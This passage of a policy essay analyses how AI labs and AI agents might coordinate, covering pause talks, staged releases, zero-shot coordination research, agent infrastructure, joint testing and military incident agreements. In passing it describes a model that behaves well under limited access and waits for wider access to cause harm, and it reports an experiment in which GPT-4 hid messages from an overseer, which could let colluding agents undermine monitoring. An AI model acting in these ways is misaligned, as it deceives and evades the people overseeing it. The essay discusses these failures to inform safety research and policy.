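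In November, Mills reported in Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

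The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of either company. Still, if people at both companies privately want to wait, the companies may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. Publishing their doubts could help a little, as when the student told the class what everyone already knew. But a rival needs to predict what executives will do, and some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit first. Keeping models internal could also make rivals harder to predict, because a company can see what its competitors sell but not what they run in their data centres.

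The companies have started to look for an agreement. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers share limits on capability and prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. A contract between rivals would need to specify where the first limit is, who checks compliance and what happens to a developer that breaks the rules. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman specified none of these.

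One proposal was to measure capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct next word-fragment a probability of one half would score 2. OpenAI published its own figures first, whereas states in a crisis seldom volunteer such information. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who accepted that publishing gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared standards were more urgent.

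Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that the scores aren't comparable because each company tests its models on its own code, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A weak model tested on very predictable code can score better than a strong one tested on unusual code. Kaplan also warned that a limit on this measure alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the measure doesn't capture. A common set of test texts, kept by an outside body, would make the scores comparable but wouldn't address the shift towards reinforcement learning.

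The companies know each other well, can talk for months and have many releases over which to learn whether a rival keeps its word, so none of this is a first encounter between strangers. They can keep practising restraint as long as no release causes a disaster.

### Turning one attempt into several

A developer can also divide a single release into smaller attempts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that models in the research stage train without an internet connection, and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It also reports that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

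An early stage of a release gives the developer another attempt if a failure does limited harm, somebody notices it, and there is time to fix the cause before the next stage. Rare faults are the hardest to notice. A trial of 30,000 sessions has a 95 percent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, but only a 3 percent chance of revealing one that occurs once in a million. If the full release then runs ten million sessions a day, the rarer fault will appear about ten times a day. That may be tolerable if each case costs a refund, but not if one case could cause a catastrophe.

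Limiting what a model may do can matter more than limiting how many people use it. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Even a trial with a hundred users could cause serious harm if one of them used such a model to attack a power company. Letting the model report flaws but not exploit them would limit the harm more reliably than restricting the number of users, as long as the restriction on exploiting flaws held.

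Small trials also reveal little about how copies of a model behave together. If the new model makes up 1 percent of the agents on a network that pairs them at random, only one meeting in 10,000 is between two copies. At 50 percent, it is one in four. Some failures occur only when many copies are running, as when robotaxis all requested help during the San Francisco power cut. A developer can look for these failures in simulation before release, but the simulation also needs realistic versions of other companies' agents.

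Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, works only while the developer controls every copy and someone can undo the damage. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose files it has published or someone has stolen. It also can't take back a secret that an agent has revealed. Rollback can also come too late, because even a person who responds within thirty-five seconds leaves time for programs as fast as those in the 2010 flash crash to take many actions.

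None of these measures gives people a second attempt if a model behaves well while its access is limited and waits for wider access before causing harm. Each stage would appear to succeed, so the developer would widen access, and the first real failure would then be irreversible. Competition makes this harder to guard against, because a developer that planned three months of limited release may cut it to two weeks when a rival launches.

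## What the distinction implies for research priorities

A developer that cuts a trial short because a rival has launched leaves more to the first encounter. Researchers can respond by building agents that do better with strangers at the first attempt, or by finding ways to give the parties more than one attempt. The case for putting zero-shot coordination first rests on four premises:

1. Some high-stakes problems meet all four conditions for a decisive first encounter.
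2. Those problems carry much of the total risk from coordination failures.
3. General methods for coordinating with strangers would work on them.
4. Cheaper preparation would not.

Moderate doubts about several premises compound. Suppose, for illustration, that decisive first encounters carry 30 percent of the total risk, cheaper preparation would remove half of that, and general methods from zero-shot research would remove a fifth of what was left. Cheaper preparation would then reduce the total risk by 15 percent, and zero-shot research would reduce it by 3 percent (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2). Reducing the risk of a war by 3 percent would still justify a lot of research, but it would be a poor reason to do that research first.

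### Do the premises hold?

A few problems probably meet all four conditions. Fast clashes between machines from hostile countries come closest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers, narrows the set of hard problems in a similar way. AI systems can exchange a great deal of information quickly, so agents with the same goal can often coordinate by having one announce its plan and the others follow. That leaves split-second decisions and situations in which communicating takes too many resources.

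Nobody has measured how much of the total risk lies in such cases. Hammond and colleagues expect failures between agents with the same goal to become rarer as AI improves, but warn that conflict and collusion could get worse. Greater ability may not stop an agent from holding out for a better deal and ending up with none, because the problem lies in its incentives. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues called for more work on mixed-motive problems, where trust and commitment matter. Zero-shot research mostly assumes shared rewards, so it concentrates on the part of the risk that general progress is most likely to shrink anyway.

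An experiment by Hammond and colleagues suggests that more capable models may still fail to coordinate. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Pairs without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while pairs with it failed in 31 of 40. Each model was following the rule it had learned, so a more capable model with the same training might do no better. Current models might notice the conflict and discuss it, if they had time.

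General methods seem less likely to work where the stakes are highest, because most of them require every designer to train on the same game. Anwar and colleagues point out that, in practice, developers would have to agree on a simulator's details or share its code. Car companies that can do that can probably also agree on which car goes first, so they would have less need for a general method. Hostile armies are unlikely to do either. Chirra and colleagues' coding agents needed only a written description of the game, which weakens this objection where the rules are known.

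Agents that coordinate well with strangers may also collude well with them, which would undermine safety schemes that use one AI system to check another. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for GPT-3.5. The success rate rose when the colluding models had background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Ideally, research on zero-shot coordination would improve useful coordination without making collusion easier, but nobody seems to know how to separate the two.

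The best argument for zero-shot research is that easier forms of preparation leave many situations uncovered. People can write rules only for situations they foresee, so only a general ability to coordinate with strangers would help in one that nobody had imagined. Preparation can also be slow. The aviation industry took decades to equip its aircraft, despite having strong reasons to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues note that reaching a new cooperative arrangement is often harder than keeping an old one, because the parties haven't yet seen it work.

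That makes zero-shot research worth funding in case of unforeseen encounters, but it doesn't justify prioritizing that research over agreements and tests for encounters people can already foresee.

Few-shot research helps with later encounters, since most partners meet again and may have changed in the meantime. But Hammond and colleagues observe that nearly all the work on zero-shot and few-shot coordination covers fairly simple games in which the agents have the same goal.

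### Which condition does each line of work remove?

| Line of work | Condition it removes or weakens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero-shot methods** | None: they help the parties succeed while all four hold | The parties see different games or want different things |
| **Fast adaptation** | No room to adapt | The first mistake is final, or the partner exploits the learner |
| **Prior agreements** | No usable lesson or prior agreement | Somebody breaks the rule, never adopts it or meets a case it doesn't cover |
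| **Tests that pair different developers' agents** | No history with the partner | Companies keep their agents secret, or an agent changes after the test |
| **Designs that buy time or keep failure reversible** | No room to adapt, and irreversible failure | The harm is physical, or people rely on being able to undo it |

Several of these research priorities are more useful together. An agent that needs three encounters to learn how its partner behaves can't do so if the first is fatal, and a second attempt helps little if the agent learned nothing from the first.

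Fast adaptation has worked best for agents that watch a partner and choose among a few ready-made models of it. A developer could therefore gain more from good models of likely partners than from a better learning method, unless the agent meets a partner that none of the models fit.

### Shared infrastructure for AI agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) argues that AI researchers have concentrated on the behavior of individual agents, the equivalent of driver training, and should also build infrastructure, the equivalent of traffic lights. This infrastructure consists of technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact.

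The delivery and warehouse agents that disagreed about silence show how the parts could fit together:

1. **Identity.** The delivery agent presents an ID for that particular running copy. The ID links to the company that answers for it, and to certificates stating, for example, which tools it can use.
2. **Communication.** Both agents use a protocol that specifies which message confirms a booking, so neither has to interpret silence.
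3. **Commitment.** The delivery company places a deposit with a third party and loses it if the lorry doesn't come.
4. **Response.** If bookings go wrong, either agent can file an incident report, and a rollback system can cancel the faulty ones.

The ID lets the warehouse look up a stranger's record, the protocol is a prior agreement, and the rollback makes some failures reversible. Together, they weaken three of the four conditions without making either agent smarter.

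Each part can fail. A protocol helps only if both sides use it, and an ID helps only if the other side recognises it. A certificate can be worse than no certificate. Chan and colleagues cite a study which found that websites whose privacy practices had been certified by one company were less trustworthy than uncertified sites. A common channel can also carry malicious instructions from one agent to the next, and an ID can help an attacker pick out a valuable target.

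A shared format doesn't guarantee a shared meaning either. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents must also connect the same words to the same actions and notice that there is something to coordinate. Two agents could exchange a valid "booking held" message that one takes as final and the other as provisional.

Adoption is uneven. In 2025, Google introduced a protocol for communication between agents, with several large companies as partners, and some software for building agents already lets a person review and stop the agents' actions. Chan and colleagues also found public databases of AI incidents, but no arrangement that committed governments or companies to respond to the reports.

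Identity systems seem to be at an earlier stage. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) presents itself as the first work to formalise the problem of tracing an agent to its owner. An investigator puts a distinctive marker, called a canary, in material that the agent will process, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for the marker. This works without requiring every agent to register. Simple markers worked almost perfectly when agents weren't trying to hide, and subtler ones still worked when they were. The method could help people learn from a failure and hold somebody responsible, but searching company records is too slow to help an agent that has a second to react.

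Chan and colleagues take no position on which parts should come first. They observe that a company can benefit from oversight and rollback even if nobody else adopts them, whereas IDs and protocols need wide use. That is a reason for a company with little money to start with rollback, and for governments and industry bodies to work on the protocols.

Dafoe and colleagues argue that "earlier is better in cooperation research" because cooperation depends so much on established vocabularies, norms and protocols. Once millions of agents use a poor protocol, replacing it becomes a coordination problem of its own. Dafoe and colleagues also report James Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions is harder and more important than cooperating within existing ones. Tewolde and colleagues' results with contracts and mediators fit that view.

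### Testing different developers' agents together

A pairing test gives two agents some history with each other before they meet in a high-stakes situation. Testers let the agents interact in a simulation and look for failures that neither developer saw when testing alone. Hayler and colleagues found such failures in the mixed pairs in Cat and Dog.

Testing agents in pairs may not be enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system, and that such failures often take time to build up. It recommends running all the agents together for many rounds in a controlled environment, using the configuration in which they will work.

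Secrecy hinders joint testing because a company may not want to give a rival its unreleased agent, even for a safety test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions this barrier and describes an early example of sharing, in which a joint exercise involving OpenAI and separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute used the same evaluation tool. Sharing a tool is easier than sharing an agent, but it doesn't show how two companies' agents interact.

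To get around this problem, *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) proposes that a regulator publish a set of reference agents, called the seed. Each developer would test its own agent against the seed without having to communicate with the others. Twenty companies would need 190 tests to cover every pair of agents, but only twenty to test each agent against the seed.

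This can work even though the companies' agents still never meet before release. Suppose the reference car at the narrow tunnel goes when heading east and waits when heading west. A new car passes the test only if it gets through smoothly in both directions, so it has to follow the same rule. In this case the regulator has created a convention by publishing the reference car, and any two cars that pass the test will be compatible with each other.

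With a badly chosen reference, the test would approve cars that can't coordinate with each other. If the reference car always drives straight in, every car that always waits will pass the test, but two of those cars will get stuck when they meet. The paper also proves that some agents would be safe with everyone but can't be identified by any correct test against the seed. A regulator that insists on a guarantee will therefore reject some safe agents.

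Updates are another weakness of testing, because a pass applies only to the version that was tested. The Singapore Consensus concludes that approving an agent can't be a single decision and that developers have to keep reassessing the agent while it is in use.

### Buying time and keeping failure reversible

Developers can also change the encounter itself by adding a delay before an action takes effect, requiring approval for the most serious actions, or routing agents through a separate channel that an operator can close without cutting off human users. The five-second trading pause in 2010 is good evidence that even a short delay can help. Chan and colleagues also point to software that can restore an agent's workspace to an earlier saved state.

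In the earlier calculation, making half of all failures recoverable would lower the chance of ruin from 71 to 42 percent, provided the parties kept learning at the same rate. One harmless rehearsal had the same effect, but rehearsing requires a willing partner, while a company can often make its own systems easier to restore without another party's agreement.

No rollback system can undo an injury caused by a robot. Chan and colleagues also warn that developers may supervise their agents less carefully if somebody else will reverse the mistakes, and suggest making users pay an insurance premium for the service. A government may refuse to slow its weapons unless its rival does the same, so delays between rivals again depend on agreements.

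### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The most developed proposal for encounters between military machines is the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They modeled it mainly on the 1972 agreement that gave American and Soviet crews common signals at sea. They also drew on prize law, which for centuries determined what ships a warship could attack or seize. Those warships, like autonomous drones, spent long periods out of contact with their governments.

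The agreement would centre on rules of the road for autonomous aircraft and vessels. Governments could also tell each other when they plan to send such systems into a disputed area, discuss problems through their armed forces and use a hotline during an incident. Horowitz and Scharre separately suggest using markings, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous a system is, and setting aside areas where no autonomous system may go.

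Verification is usually the weak point of agreements about software, because nobody can see a rival's code. Horowitz and Scharre propose writing rules about outward behaviour instead. An observer can see whether a drone kept its distance from a ship, even though they can't tell what its program would do in a war.

They also want rules that each side would follow out of self-interest. One candidate is a "shoot-second posture", under which an autonomous system fires only if fired upon. If both sides adopted it and both systems worked as intended, neither system would start a fight. A government could announce the rule unilaterally, much as a driver might announce that he will keep right and advise everyone else to do the same.

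The rule would still need careful definitions. In the earlier example of the patrol drone that routinely jams radios, each government could believe that its own machine had shot second. A list of which actions count as attacks would therefore be at least as valuable as the promise itself.

Current rules may leave drones unprotected. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, this would have broken the incidents-at-sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Extending these rules to drones would be a modest start.

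An agreement may not achieve much. Before the First World War, prize law required steps that submarines couldn't take without exposing themselves to attack, and the rules collapsed under unrestricted submarine warfare. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. A marking that the other side trusts but misreads could be more dangerous than no marking. Scenario exercises described in War on the Rocks suggest that such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis.

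That last finding limits the proposal but does not defeat it, because the agreement is mainly meant to stop a small incident from becoming a crisis. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) adds that hostile countries have agreed on rules for their encounters in earlier periods of tension and military innovation.

Governments have not adopted the proposal. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) still presents it as something that could build on American-Chinese talks about maritime incidents. Sixty countries have endorsed a broader declaration on responsible military use of AI, but its principles don't specify how a drone should act when a ship approaches.

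Very little money has gone into the idea. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to study whether the agreement was feasible. After an expert workshop that the project made possible, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on such measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before. If that offhand guess was even roughly right, a few more full-time researchers could make a large difference.

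### What benchmarks would have to measure

Existing benchmarks give little help in choosing among these lines of work. Tewolde and colleagues found in April 2026 that only two of the hundreds of benchmarks tracked by three popular leaderboards dealt with multi-agent settings. A useful benchmark would need four features that few tests combine.

**Unfamiliar partners.** Much of the research tests agents with partners from other runs of the same training method, as Nekoei and colleagues complained in 2023. This can overstate how well the agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested seven language models in a signalling game, and pairs of different models consistently did worse than pairs of copies. Test partners should include people as well as agents from different companies and training methods, and they should be kept secret so that developers can't train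 on them.

The benchmark should include unequal payoffs, so that the sides sometimes prefer different solutions and can gain by hiding what they want. Otherwise it won't test bargaining, where Hammond and colleagues expect general progress to help least.

When a first failure would be severe, an average score can hide the risk. Suppose one agent earns 9 points in every game, while another earns 10 but has a 1 percent chance per game of a fatal mistake, which scores nothing. The second has the better average, 9.9, but only a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred games. Adaptation regret, which adds up the points an agent loses while learning, would also hide this risk unless the fatal mistake ended the series. Detecting rare failures also requires long tests, and many tests of language models so far have used only 50 or 100 games.

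Each agent should receive its own slightly wrong description of the game and have to guess how wrong its partner's is. Anwar and colleagues' agents knew the general pattern of errors in advance, so a harder test would withhold that pattern too.

Researchers could then run the same games under several conditions: with no preparation, with one rehearsal, with a one-page rule that both sides had read, and with the power to undo one move. If agents with no preparation did nearly as well as the others, even in games with all four features, the case for putting zero-shot research first would be much stronger. If the one-page rule removed most of the failures, writing such rules and persuading rivals to adopt them would be the better use of the money.
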